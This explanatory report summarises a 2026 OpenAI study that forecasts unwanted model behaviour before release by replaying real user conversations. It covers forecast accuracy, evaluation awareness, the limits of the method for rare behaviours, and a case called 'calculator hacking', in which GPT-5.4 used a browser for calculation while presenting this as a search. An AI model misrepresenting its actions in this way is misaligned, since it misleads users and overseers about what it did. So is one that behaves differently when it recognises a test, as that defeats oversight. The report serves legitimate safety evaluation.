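*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to reduce the problem by taking prompts from actual use. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for unwanted behaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations and compare the results with their forecast.

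OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its forecasts of how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur before looking at the results. The median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

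When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past, cover only some of these behaviours. For those, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time.

Assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was a stronger baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave a better forecast than this baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on average. It gave better forecasts for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

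The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real conversations. The rates should have matched those in real use if the simulation had reproduced the same conditions, but they did not. The researchers suspect the main reason was a difference in how they generated the replies, which they have since corrected. They calculate that without such differences, the largest error from the change in prompts would have been a factor of about 2.5.

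Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested, which matters because recognizing a test could affect how it behaves. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of the examples from conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

The sample leaves out OpenAI's business customers, conversations with attached files and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Researchers outside the company cannot see the conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so the older public prompts gave less accurate but still useful results.

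OpenAI says the simulation method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit could occur almost 5,000 times a day. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the imbalance, as in importance sampling. That could help with rare prompts that already occur in past conversations. But if a new model can use a tool that its predecessor lacked, people may start sending prompts that appear in no earlier conversation, and reweighting past conversations can't account for those.
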